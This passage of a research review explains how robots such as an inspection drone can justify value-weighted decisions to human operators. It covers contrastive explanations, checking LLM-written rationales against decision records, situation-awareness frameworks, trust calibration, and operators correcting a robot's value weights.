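The drone's scores can be filtered by a foil in much the same way. If wᵢ is the weight of value i, and vᵢ(x) and vᵢ(f) are the scores of the chosen option and the foil on that value, then the value contributes

Δᵢ = wᵢ(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(f))

to the choice, and the contributions add up to the difference between the two totals.

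| Contrast | Coverage | People's safety | Preserving the drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour over direct route | −0.06 | +0.40 | +0.04 | +0.38 |
| Detour over early return | +0.12 | 0 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The first row becomes "The drone took the detour rather than the direct route because avoiding the risk to the worker outweighed losing two photographs." The second becomes "The drone took the detour rather than flying home because four more photographs outweighed the extra risk to the drone."

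The two answers cite different values even though the drone made one decision with one set of weights. Safety has the largest weight, but the detour and the early return both keep clear of the worker and score 1.0 on safety, so it makes no difference between them. Coverage favors the detour over the early return but counts against it when compared with the direct route, which would have produced more photographs.

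The program can identify the deciding value by removing each contribution in turn and checking whether the result changes. The direct route would have won by 0.02 without safety. The detour would still have won by 0.34 without the contribution from preserving the drone, so that value can be left out of the first answer. In the second contrast, the early return would have won by 0.06 without coverage. Each sentence therefore names the value that decided the choice and the main disadvantage of that choice.

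The sentences don't show how close the second decision was. If the owner had doubled the weight on preserving the drone, the detour and the early return would have tied. An operator who thinks the wind forecast was too optimistic should know this, because the drone would have returned early if the forecast had been slightly worse.

If the operator names no foil, Winikoff's rule for combining valid foils would include both safety and coverage in the explanation. The operator would be told that the drone avoided the direct route because of the worker and continued the survey because there were more joints to photograph. Research on planning uses similar comparisons to explain trade-offs between whole plans.

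### Templates and language models

Once a program has selected the reasons, it can put them into a template, a sentence with gaps for the names of options and values. The coffee program uses one to produce clauses such as "I needed to pay shop in order to getCoffee shop." The wording is clumsy, but a reader can match every clause to a factor in the explanation. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) also describes developers writing fixed messages for common failures. Both approaches require someone to anticipate the kinds of answers the robot will need.

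A large language model can phrase answers that nobody anticipated, and can draw on logs that developers intended for their own use. The survey cites González-Santamarta and colleagues for using language models to analyse robots' log files and explain the robots' behaviour. On a robot that runs ROS, programs called nodes exchange messages and write entries in a log. An operator would struggle to read thousands of these entries, so a short summary could help a lot.

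A log may show that the planner sent out a new path without showing the scores that led to it. A language model asked for the reason may then give a plausible one that the log can't confirm. Language models can also misjudge how a robot's parts are connected. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), 297 of the 300 wrong answers were about whether two nodes exchanged messages. This matters for explanations because a drone can have detoured because of a worker only if its detection of the worker reached the planner. The test asked about the design of ROS systems, though, so the results don't measure how often models misreport decisions.

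Some systems give a language model a description of the scene. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) describes a chain of ROS nodes in which one takes a camera image, another captions it, and a third uses a language model to write about the robot's surroundings and the rationale for its decision. A caption such as "a man standing near a pipe" is evidence that the man was there, but not that the planner took him into account, so a rationale based on the caption alone would be a guess.

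The same system produces a heatmap meant to show which parts of the image influenced the caption. It generates the map with a different neural network from the one that writes the caption, so the map may not show what influenced the caption either.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) adds the robot's predicted trajectory to the images. This brings the explanation closer to what the robot will do and should help people anticipate its movements, but a trajectory doesn't show why the robot moves that way.

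It seems safer to have a program select the reasons from the record and use the language model only to phrase them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) takes a related approach by grounding a language model's explanations in an ontology. Even then, someone has to check that the model hasn't added anything while making the sentences more natural.

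### Checking each sentence against the record

Suppose a language model turns the drone's record into an explanation that reads well but is only partly right: "The drone left its route because a worker was standing underneath. It took the detour rather than flying home to protect the worker and photograph more joints. The wind was about to drop, so it had enough charge. People's safety always comes first."

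| Claim | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A worker was under the route, so the drone left it | A detection of a person; safety contributed +0.40 | Supported |
| It chose the detour over flying home to photograph more joints | Coverage contributed +0.12 | Supported |
| It chose the detour over flying home to protect the worker | Safety contributed 0 | Not a reason for this choice |
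| The wind was about to drop | A forecast of steady wind | Contradicted |
| People's safety always comes first | Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and no absolute limit | False |

The claim about protecting the worker is the hardest to recognize as false, because the detour did protect him or her, though no better than flying home would have. The last claim describes a large weight as a strict priority, but this drone would choose a route with a small enough chance of flying over someone if it yielded more photographs. An operator who believed the claim might send the drone over a busy site.

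A checker has to split each sentence into separate claims, since one sentence can contain both a true reason and a false one. It can compare a claim about the situation with the beliefs the drone recorded at the time. For a claim that includes "because", it can look up the value's contribution or recalculate the decision without that factor. A claim about priorities has to match the weights and limits. The checker should also look for omissions, such as the extra risk to the drone in the second contrast.

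A program can do much of the checking with simple arithmetic if the language model has to attach a record entry to every claim. It can reject any claim that has no entry or whose entry has the wrong sign. Deciding whether a sentence means the same as its entry is harder, and a second language model used for this could make its own mistakes. For an urgent decision, a dull template may be better.

People can make this kind of mistake too. In Winikoff's experiment, software generated the explanations and a person put them into English. In one scenario, the search-and-rescue drone delivers supplies to a rescuer, but in the full explanation its task is to guide the rescuer. The error could have come from the English wording or from the goal tree, and comparing the sentence with the software's output would show which.

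An explanation can match the record and still be wrong about the decision if the record is incomplete. Engineers can test for this by rerunning the planner on the stored beliefs, options and weights. If it makes a different choice, such as sending the drone home, something that affected the original choice is missing from the record.

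## What human operators need from an explanation

An explanation that matches the drone's record in every detail can still be useless to the operator if it arrives after the battery has run out, lists twelve factors when there is time to read one, or gives waypoint numbers that only the software team understands. Giving no explanation can also cause problems. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues warn that a vehicle's behaviour can be valid but confusing, which can lead to aborted missions.

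### Two frameworks built on situation awareness

Endsley's three levels (perceiving, comprehending and projecting) describe what a person knows about a situation. Two research groups have turned them into lists of what a machine should tell that person.

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) divide the information an operator needs into three levels. Level 1 of their model, SAT, covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 covers its predictions, with the chance of success and any uncertainty. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, sort the information by the question it answers: what the system did, why it did it, and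 what it will do next or would do if conditions changed.

The table applies both to the inspection drone's detour.

| Level | SAT | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: ten joints. About to leave the route. | Person detected, battery low. Leaving the route. |
| 2 | Staying on the route would put a person at risk. | The goal is ten joints, but avoiding a person outweighs two photographs. |
| 3 | Eight joints, then home, if the wind holds. | Eight joints, then home. With nobody there, it would have kept to the route. |

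Chen and colleagues put the mission's goals at level 1, so the operator sees what the robot is trying to do before seeing any reasons. SAFE-AI puts the goals at level 2 because they explain the robot's behaviour. The order hardly matters to an operator who wrote the mission order an hour ago, but someone who takes over the drone mid-flight needs the goals first.

Neither framework treats values as a separate category. In SAT, values would be part of the reasoning at level 2. SAFE-AI puts objectives, constraints, costs and rewards at level 2, and the effect of weighting the objectives differently at level 3. An operator who asks what the drone would have done with a lower weight on safety is therefore asking a level 3 question.

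Chen and colleagues treat their levels as independent, whereas Endsley's build on one another. They argue that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. An operator can read "Leaving the route, eight photographs expected" in two seconds and, if content with that result, let the drone carry on without knowing how it ranks safety and coverage.

SAFE-AI bases the content of an explanation on the job of the person receiving it. Designers list each person's goals, the decisions those goals require, and the information each decision requires. In a planetary rover example, an engineer looks after the vehicle and a scientist looks after its experiments. Both need to know which experiment comes next. Only the engineer needs to know how much battery the current path uses, and only the scientist needs to know which features led the software to classify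 a rock as it did.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 article on SAT, describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot weighs competing "motivators", such as completing the mission and staying able to carry out later ones, so displaying its top motivator showed people something close to its values. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used four versions of the display: one with only SAT level 1 information, one that added the top motivator, one that also added predictions, and one that added uncertainty as well.

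People understood the robot's reasons better when the display added predictions to the motivator. They also predicted its future state better and trusted it more, with no change in workload. The 2018 article reports no gain from adding the motivator alone. The motivator may have added little because the level 1 display already showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that showing operators a robot's priorities is enough to make them understand it.

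### When to explain

People are more likely to want an explanation when a robot's behavior surprises them. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) gave 33 students and academics written scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and indicated whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

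If the published model uses the ratings as people gave them, it implies that about 42% of those who were "not at all surprised" still wanted an explanation, rising to 71% one point higher on the surprise scale. These figures are based on 120 answers from the 33 people. Every scenario contained an action that the researchers expected to be surprising, so the results are limited evidence about routine behaviour.

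To detect surprises, Wang and colleagues give the robot a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects after each action a. When the robot is about to do b after a, it applies this rule:

if b is not in N(a), explain b and add it to N(a)

A robot that starts with empty sets will explain everything once. Designers can avoid this by entering pairs of actions that belong together, such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate sets for each user, so that the person who ordered the cleaning doesn't have to hear why the robot is going to the kitchen.

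Suppose the drone's set for "photograph joint 6" contains only "fly to joint 7". The drone will explain its first detour at that point and treat later ones as expected. If a worker caused the first detour and the battery causes the next, the drone will stay silent, and the operator will probably assume there is another worker. The sets would need to record reasons as well as actions. Wang and colleagues have a working software prototype but have not yet tested the rule with users.

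Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, weigh the benefit of an explanation against the cost of the interruption. In their treasure-hunting game, drones search a maze and recommend a path to a human player. They call their explanations "justifications", by which they mean explanations timed to a mismatch in expectations and intended to persuade. The program estimates the value of giving one as

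V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

D is the difference between the expected reward of the drones' recommendation and the reward the player expects from his or her own plan. T measures how far the two paths diverge, giving more weight to differences near the player. The Greek letters are parameters that designers tune. The drones explain only if V is greater than the cost of interrupting.

Ten graduate students watched videos of the game and rated how useful an explanation would be at various moments. Moments chosen by the formula averaged 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn. The formula and the four-turn schedule both produced five explanations in 21 turns, so the formula's advantage over the schedule came from timing rather than frequency.

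The program can't observe what the player is planning, so it assumes that the player still has the last recommendation in mind. That assumption works when the player's information is out of date, but not when the player knows all the facts and disagrees about what matters. An operator who wanted more coverage might object to the inspection drone's detour on every flight, but the estimated mismatch would stay at zero as long as the drone kept to the plan it had last announced.

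Robots can also wait until people ask for an explanation. This spares busy operators interruptions, but they can only ask about something they have noticed. If a drone follows its weights and flies straight over a worker, an operator looking at another screen won't know to ask why.

### How much to say

Wang and colleagues also had their participants rate six explanations of each action from 1 to 5. The highest-rated, averaging 4.38, gave the key circumstances behind the action. In the dishwasher example, this explanation was that the robot has to open the door first because it can't do so with its hands full. Adding a redundant action lowered the average to 4.06. A long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and a long list of its intentions scored 3.34. Stating only the overall goal scored 1.59, hardly better than restating the action, which scored 1.53.

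Explanations that cited the goal did far worse here than in the household study by Kopecka and colleagues, where they did about as well as those that cited beliefs. The user in the kitchen had often just given the robot its goal, and hearing it repeated doesn't explain why the robot left the cups behind. None of the six explanations included a valuing, so the ratings don't show whether people would have wanted one.

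In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) seem at first to recommend giving several reasons rather than a single, well-chosen one. They studied 21 people who worked with software for autonomous underwater vehicles. The participants all watched the same three missions, in which an operator asked a chat program questions about a vehicle, such as why it was spiralling upwards. One group of seven saw several detailed reasons, another seven saw one detailed reason, and the remaining seven saw several short reasons.

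Several short reasons worked best. When asked whether the explanations had improved their understanding of what the vehicles were doing, people who saw several short reasons gave an average rating of 6.14 out of 7, compared with 5.57 for several detailed reasons and 5.19 for a single detailed one. For understanding how the vehicles worked, the averages were 5.57, 5.05 and 4.81. Short reasons probably suited this group because its members already knew the details. In earlier research by Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations, people without special training did best with explanations that were both complete and detailed.

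The advice from the two robot studies conflicts less than it seems to. Wang's kitchen robot had access to its actual reason for going to the dishwasher. The chat program had to infer the underwater vehicle's reasons from patchy communications, using a decision tree built from an expert's commentary on videos. The several reasons it gave were alternative guesses, such as that the vehicle might be surfacing for a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, each with "medium confidence". When the program offered only its best guess and later replaced it, it appeared inconsistent. A program that has the drone's decision record should therefore give the deciding reason, while one that is guessing over a bad radio link should list the likely reasons.

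In *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, Daronnat (2022) found that descriptive explanations affected participants more positively than prescriptive ones.

### The operator's concepts

A drone plans with coordinates, joint numbers and units of charge, but its operator may think in terms of "the north end of the pipe" or "before the shift changes". *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) proposes automatic *model extensions*, which add such spatial and temporal concepts to the planner's model. For the drone, an extension might define the north end as joints 7 to 10 and count it as finished once there is a photograph of each. The operator could then ask why the drone didn't finish the north end first, and the planner could make a plan that does so and compare it with the original.

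A qualitative study with underwater vehicles suggested that people could use the added concepts to ask questions and the agent could use them to answer. The concepts also helped people express what they wanted from the mission. This second benefit could matter more, since an operator who can say "finish the north end before the shift changes" may have fewer questions afterwards.

A planner's model and a person's can use the same vocabulary but differ on the facts. *Model reconciliation*, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper on explaining plans, addresses these differences. The planner keeps its own model and an estimate of the person's. When a plan is the best one in the planner's model but looks wrong in the person's, the explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, preferably the smallest set that makes the plan the best one there too.

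An operator who knows the drone's weights but hasn't seen the worker would score the direct route 0.90 and the detour 0.88, so the detour looks like a mistake. Adding the worker to the operator's model lowers the direct route's score to 0.50 and removes the disagreement, so the drone doesn't need to mention the wind or its battery.

Another operator has seen the worker but believes the drone's weights are 0.8 for coverage and 0.1 each for safety and preserving the drone. With those weights, the direct route scores 0.87 and the detour 0.81, even with the worker present. The drone has to state its actual weights, because further facts about the worker would not help.

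Correcting the operator's model can explain why the drone chose a detour, but the operator may still think the drone's weights are wrong. This kind of reconciliation changes only the person's model, and it works well when the robot is right. If the drone has misidentified a shape on the ground that the operator knows is a tarpaulin, the drone's model needs correcting instead.

Both methods are easier to apply if the robot can identify who is asking, because the facts people lack vary from person to person and change over the weeks. Wang's separate sets for each user are a simple kind of personalisation. Ferran Gebellí of PAL Robotics and several co-authors went further in a 2025 paper on CoreSense's publication list, using large language models to personalise a robot's explanations. A language model can easily reword an answer for a nurse or an engineer, but it needs a reliable record of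 what that person already knows to decide what to leave out, and people's own reports are a poor substitute.

### Feeling informed

The evidence on self-reports comes from a five-week trial described in *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025). An autonomous robot patrolled patients' rooms in the rehabilitation unit of a care centre for mostly elderly patients. It sent an alert to the staff's phones if it found someone on the floor, someone standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants filled in a total of 105 questionnaires. They answered six multiple-choice questions about how the robot worked and what it would do, and rated how well they understood each point. The researchers converted both the answers and the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing among the five options would score about 0.2.

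An introductory tutorial raised people's confidence more than their knowledge. Among the 19 people who answered both before and after the tutorial, the average test score on topics it covered rose from 0.13 to 0.42, and self-rated understanding rose from 0.14 to 0.53. On topics it didn't cover, self-rated understanding still rose from 0.16 to 0.41, while the test score rose from 0.24 to 0.30, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

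The gap between people's confidence and their understanding remained once the robot was at work. The longer people had used its app, the more confident they were that they understood the robot, even on points they had had no opportunity to learn. On those points, longer use correlated with lower test scores (−0.40). On points they could have learned, longer use correlated strongly with confidence (0.62) but barely with test scores (0.10, not statistically significant).

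Gebellí and colleagues think that staff made plausible guesses about what they didn't know, and that nothing in the robot's behaviour corrected those guesses. During an alert, staff could press a button marked "explain me more", but people who think they already understand have little reason to press it.

The trial did not compare staff who received explanations with staff who didn't, and the group kept changing with shifts and holidays, so it can't show that explanations fail. It does show that staff saying "I understand this robot" is weak evidence that they do. This also weakens the underwater study, where experts only rated their own improvement. The six questions didn't test whether staff understood the robot's priorities, such as what it would put first if two patients needed help.

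### Trust and better decisions

More trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. Luebbers and colleagues provide the clearest warning, though they present their result as a success. They paid 91 people to play the treasure hunt online. Some players saw a justification based on outcomes, such as how many treasures the new and old paths would yield on average. Others saw one based on the environment, a map showing the probability of finding treasure at different places. A control group saw no justification.

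| Justification | Moves that followed the advice | Treasures found | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 83% | 8.9 | 1.35 |
| Environment | 73% | 7.4 | 2.06 |
| None | 71% | 6.3 | 1.90 |

Players who saw predicted outcomes followed the drones more often, decided faster and found more treasure. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of justification gives no insight into the drones' reasoning. It helped because the drones were good at finding treasure, so players who followed them more closely found more (a correlation of 0.77). No group played with unreliable drones. With such drones, players who saw predicted outcomes might have found less treasure because they followed so readily, while the slower players with the maps might have caught some of the errors.

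The inspection drone could persuade its operator in the same way by saying, "The detour will bring back four more photographs than flying home." This is true, but it leaves out the wind forecast, which the choice depends on.

Chen and colleagues answer this problem with *calibration*, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. They distinguish four main outcomes: an operator can accept a good plan, override a good plan, accept a bad plan, or override a bad plan. A transparent display should help operators accept more good plans and override more bad ones, and it should lower their trust in an unreliable robot.

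How often operators comply with a robot doesn't show how good their decisions are. Suppose 90 of a drone's 100 plans are good. An operator who accepts all 100 makes 90 right decisions. An operator who rejects five of the good plans and eight of the bad ones makes 93 right decisions, but complies only 87% of the time.

A robot can help by stating how sure it is. According to the 2018 article on SAT, studies have found that people and machines perform better together when people are given information about uncertainty. This information can even raise trust in a less reliable system, because people see that the system reports its limits. Helldin and colleagues found that showing a classifier's uncertainty improved both trust and accuracy but slowed people down and added to their workload, while Mercado and colleagues found no such drawbacks with a planning agent. In the squad robot experiment,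 displaying uncertainty did not further improve awareness. The inspection drone's operator would probably get most of the benefit from one clause, "if the wind holds", because a stronger wind would make the detour the wrong choice.

Researchers can also test what people have understood instead of asking how satisfied they are. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, questions the person about the situation, and compares the answers with the truth. Sanneman and Shah's framework tests explanations in a similar way, with questions at all three levels. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) applies this kind of test to explanations of an AI teammate. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* applies it to replays of a real car's journeys on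 public roads in Las Vegas, with 100 online participants.

Questions about the drone might cover its charge, why it left the route, and whether it will photograph joint 9. A question about its values would have to involve a changed situation, for example what the drone would do if the detour produced only four photographs. The detour's total would then fall to 0.76, below the 0.82 for flying home, so the drone would fly home. An operator who remembered only that the drone puts people first could rule out the direct route but would have to guess between the detour and flying home.

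### What standards and the law ask for

According to Gavriilidis and colleagues, IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines groups ranging from expert operators to the general public and lawmakers, each of which needs different information in a different amount of detail. The standard is voluntary, so robot makers have no deadline to comply.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as the circumstances require, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved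 the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 14 doesn't require a robot to give reasons for each decision or to state how it ranks safety and coverage. A maker could meet much of it with good training, a clear display and a stop button.

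## Whether explanations help keep a robot aligned with human goals

An operator can end a drone's flight with a stop button, but the drone will make the same choice next time unless the operator changes what produced it. Explanations could help the operator do this. If the robot states the values behind a choice, the operator can notice a mismatch with what he or she wants and correct it, so that the robot then chooses differently.

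### A correction to the drone

Suppose the operator needs the inspection drone for another flight an hour later. The drone explains that it is taking the detour rather than flying home because four more photographs outweigh the extra risk to itself. Today the operator disagrees, so they lower the weight on coverage from 0.30 to 0.15, raise the weight on preserving the drone from 0.20 to 0.35, and leave the weight on people's safety at 0.50.

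| Option | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Detour | 0.88 | 0.865 |
| Return | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The return now scores 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.50 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 0.91, so the drone goes home.

The explanation helped because it compared the right two options. If the operator had asked why the drone left the direct route, the explanation would have mentioned the worker, and the operator might have concluded that the drone was already being careful enough.

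A veto without an explanation is hard for the drone to interpret. An operator who rejects the detour may want the drone back sooner or may want the two missing photographs, and these call for opposite changes. Even the order "fly home instead" reveals little. If c is the weight on coverage and d the weight on preserving the drone, the return beats the detour whenever

0.3d > 0.4c

so the order shows only that d should be more than a third larger than c. It shows nothing about the weight on safety, because both options keep clear of the worker.

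In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman gives that name to a two-way process in which a person teaches an agent what they want and the agent shows what it has learned so far. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain why this should help. A good teacher keeps track of what the pupil believes, but people may find it impossible to follow a robot's changing estimate of what they want. If the robot displays its estimate, they can see what is missing. Experiments have mostly tested this reasoning one part at a time.

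### Noticing the mismatch

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan tested whether people can tell that a robot's priorities differ from theirs. Their planner adds up the weighted costs of several concerns, much as the drone adds up its scores. To explain a plan, the program looks for an alternative that does noticeably better on each concern, one concern at a time. It considers only plans that can't be improved on one concern without getting worse on another. It then fills in a template with what the alternative would gain and lose, and a statement that the gain wasn't worth the loss.

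This method would compare the drone's detour with both the direct route and the early return, so the operator would see the second comparison without asking for it.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to deliver a package inside a building. It could save time, avoid collisions, or stay out of private areas, but often could not do all three at once. Participants received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices. In half of the scenarios the robot had planned with the same priorities, and in the rest it had used different ones chosen at random. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group of 50 people also saw the trade-off explanations, while the other 49 did not.

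The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The published model implies roughly these rates of correct answers for an average participant and question:

| Information | Priorities matched | Priorities differed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and estimates | 68% | 44% |
| Plan, estimates and explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people were no better than chance at noticing when the robot's priorities were wrong, and they were about as confident then as when its priorities were right. With explanations, they did much better but still missed about a quarter of these cases.

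The gain may be smaller for a real operator, who rarely has a price list. The explanations also showed competing plans with their figures, so participants could work out that one was cheaper without learning much about the robot's reasoning. That would be enough to catch a bad plan, but it might not be enough to correct the robot's priorities, which participants had no chance to do in the experiment.

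### Learning a robot's priorities

A robot might also demonstrate its priorities. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated self-driving car chose examples of its own driving to show people. An example on an empty road teaches little, because cautious and aggressive cars behave alike there, but merging close to another car reveals much more about the car's priorities.

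The program chooses its examples by keeping a list of possible sets of weights and simulating a viewer who rules some out after each clip. A perfect viewer would need only one clip, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the most successful version assumed that viewers rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

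After watching the clips, participants chose which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. Their scores also depended on how confident they were. People taught by the best version did better than those who saw the single clip meant for a perfect viewer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those who saw eight randomly chosen clips (p = 0.23).

Huang and colleagues then found that one-sided examples misled people. Those who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither. When the program included both kinds of manoeuvre, the people it taught did better than those shown random clips, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

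An operator who has watched the inspection drone make twenty detours could make the same mistake and conclude that it never flies over people. With its original weights, the drone flies over a spot whenever the chance that somebody is there is below 5%. The operator would learn more from a simulated flight where that chance is 4% than from another twenty detours.

Stating the weights directly is simpler when a robot has them in readable form. Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to test whether people have understood them. People can describe in their own words what the robot considers, pick those factors from a list and weight them, choose between routes as the robot would, or plan the best route by its standards. The last test compares the reward R of the person's plan ξᴴ with that of the robot's best plan ξ*:

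score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

For example, someone whose plan earns 90% of the best possible reward scores 0.9. The 2021 paper only proposes the experiment, but *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports a similar one. Stating the weights worked well whether the robot had few factors or many, but giving all or nearly all of them increased people's workload. Combining factors into broader ones was the next best method, and it reduced the workload in complex settings. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) studies this trade-off further.

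The drone's three weights would be easy to display, but weights or scores may not be enough without the facts they apply to. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people studied an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, which resemble the drone's scores on its three values. Others saw a map of what the agent was paying attention to, and others saw both or neither. Only people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The drone's operator would likewise need to know about the worker to understand a high score for safety.

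### Robots that learn from the answers

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, came closest to testing the whole loop. In their browser game, a student commands three simulated scouts crossing an unknown map. The scouts' possible goals are saving time, investigating suspected bombs, exploring, and collecting resources. Only the student knows the percentage weight of each goal, and the scouts start by giving each one 25%.

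In each round, every scout proposes a path and the student accepts or rejects it. The scouts assume that the student will probably accept a proposal if it makes the team's plans better:

P(accept) = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βB))

A and B are how good the plans are with and without the proposal, according to the scouts' current estimate of the student's values, and β is how reliably the student chooses the better of the two. After each answer, the scouts adjust their estimate so that the answer would have been more likely. For example, if the student accepts a path towards a suspected bomb, the scouts raise their estimate of the weight the student puts on bombs.

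The scouts also assume that the student is trying to teach them. The student can answer three proposals with eight combinations of yes and no, and the scouts assume the student chose the one that would bring the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had earlier formalized this idea, with people acting partly to teach and robots interpreting their actions accordingly.

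Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 students in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals. A second also saw a brief reason for each, such as that the path was among the fastest 1%. The third saw full explanations, which also covered what each path would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate was changing. The learning method was the same for all three groups.

| Explanation | Agreement between scouts' estimate and student's values (τ) | Student's knowledge of scouts' estimate | Average time |
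|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Did not improve | 20.8 min |
| Brief | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 min |
| Full | 0.5 | Most accurate | 32.3 min |

Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the scouts had about 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order at 0.5, compared with 60% at 0.2. Because the scouts learned in the same way in every group, the difference must come from the students' answers, which taught the scouts better when the students saw reasons.

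The scouts did not learn significantly more when students received full explanations instead of brief ones, though the students understood the scouts better and spent ten more minutes on the game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that students may have had no attention to spare, or that yes-or-no feedback was too crude to convey what they had learned. The second problem would not affect a drone operator who can change the weights directly.

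This is good evidence that explanations can improve a robot's knowledge of what people want. It is less certain that they also improve the mission. The results exclude 13 students as statistical outliers, and Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to future work. A correct ranking of values also doesn't guarantee the right choice. A drone with weights of 0.24 for coverage, 0.50 for safety and 0.26 for itself would rank its values in the same order as the operator's corrected weights. But it would still take the detour, which would score 0.874 against 0.856 for the return.

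Learning from people may also help less when the robot already knows roughly what they want. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024), a robot inferred people's values from their choices as they worked together. When the robot started without a good estimate of those values, learning them improved people's trust and their opinion of its performance.

Later work has not settled whether explanations help keep a robot aligned with human goals. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, still describe value alignment as a problem that researchers often model as a game between a person and a robot. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review, concludes that researchers do not yet understand well how interaction between people and autonomous agents affects alignment. No experiment seems to have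 tested whether a physical robot makes better choices on later missions after it explains itself and an operator corrects it.

### Accurate explanations of bad values

A drone that gives too little weight to people's safety can still explain its decisions accurately. With weights of 0.8 for coverage and 0.1 each for safety and itself, it would fly over the worker and could truthfully report that two photographs outweighed the risk. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence* separates normative alignment, in which an agent's behaviour fits people's preferences and social norms, from epistemic alignment, in which people can interpret, audit and correct what it is trying to do. The drone's report provides some epistemic alignment but no normative alignment.

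The report is still worth having because an operator who reads it can change the weights before the next flight. Sukkerd's results support this, because people caught far more mismatched priorities when they saw the trade-offs. But the report helps only if a reader objects to the robot's priorities. If the owner also cares more about the photographs than about the worker, the explanation will change nothing unless it reaches somebody else, such as a safety officer or the regulator.

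A value that nobody stored in the robot is harder to notice. If the drone has no term for privacy, privacy contributes nothing to any option and will never appear in an explanation built from those contributions. The operator could read many accurate explanations without learning that the drone photographs people's gardens. Sanneman and Shah's list test partly helps, because it mixes factors the robot uses with factors it ignores. An operator who wrongly ticked privacy would discover the gap, but only if someone had put privacy on the list.

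### Corrections that go wrong

The operator's correction to the drone was larger than it needed to be. With the new weights, a detour that brought back all ten photographs would score 0.895, still less than the 0.91 for flying home with four. The operator probably didn't intend that. Weights of 0.20 for coverage, 0.50 for safety and 0.30 for the drone would have led to the same flight today, with 0.88 for flying home and 0.87 for the detour, but would have let the drone continue if the detour had produced nine photographs.

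The new weights will also apply tomorrow, even if nobody needs the drone for a second flight then. A robot can reduce this risk by asking the operator whether a change is meant to be permanent. It can also rerun earlier missions with the new weights and show the operator which choices would have changed. The operator then gets the explanation before the correction takes effect, while it is still easy to revise.

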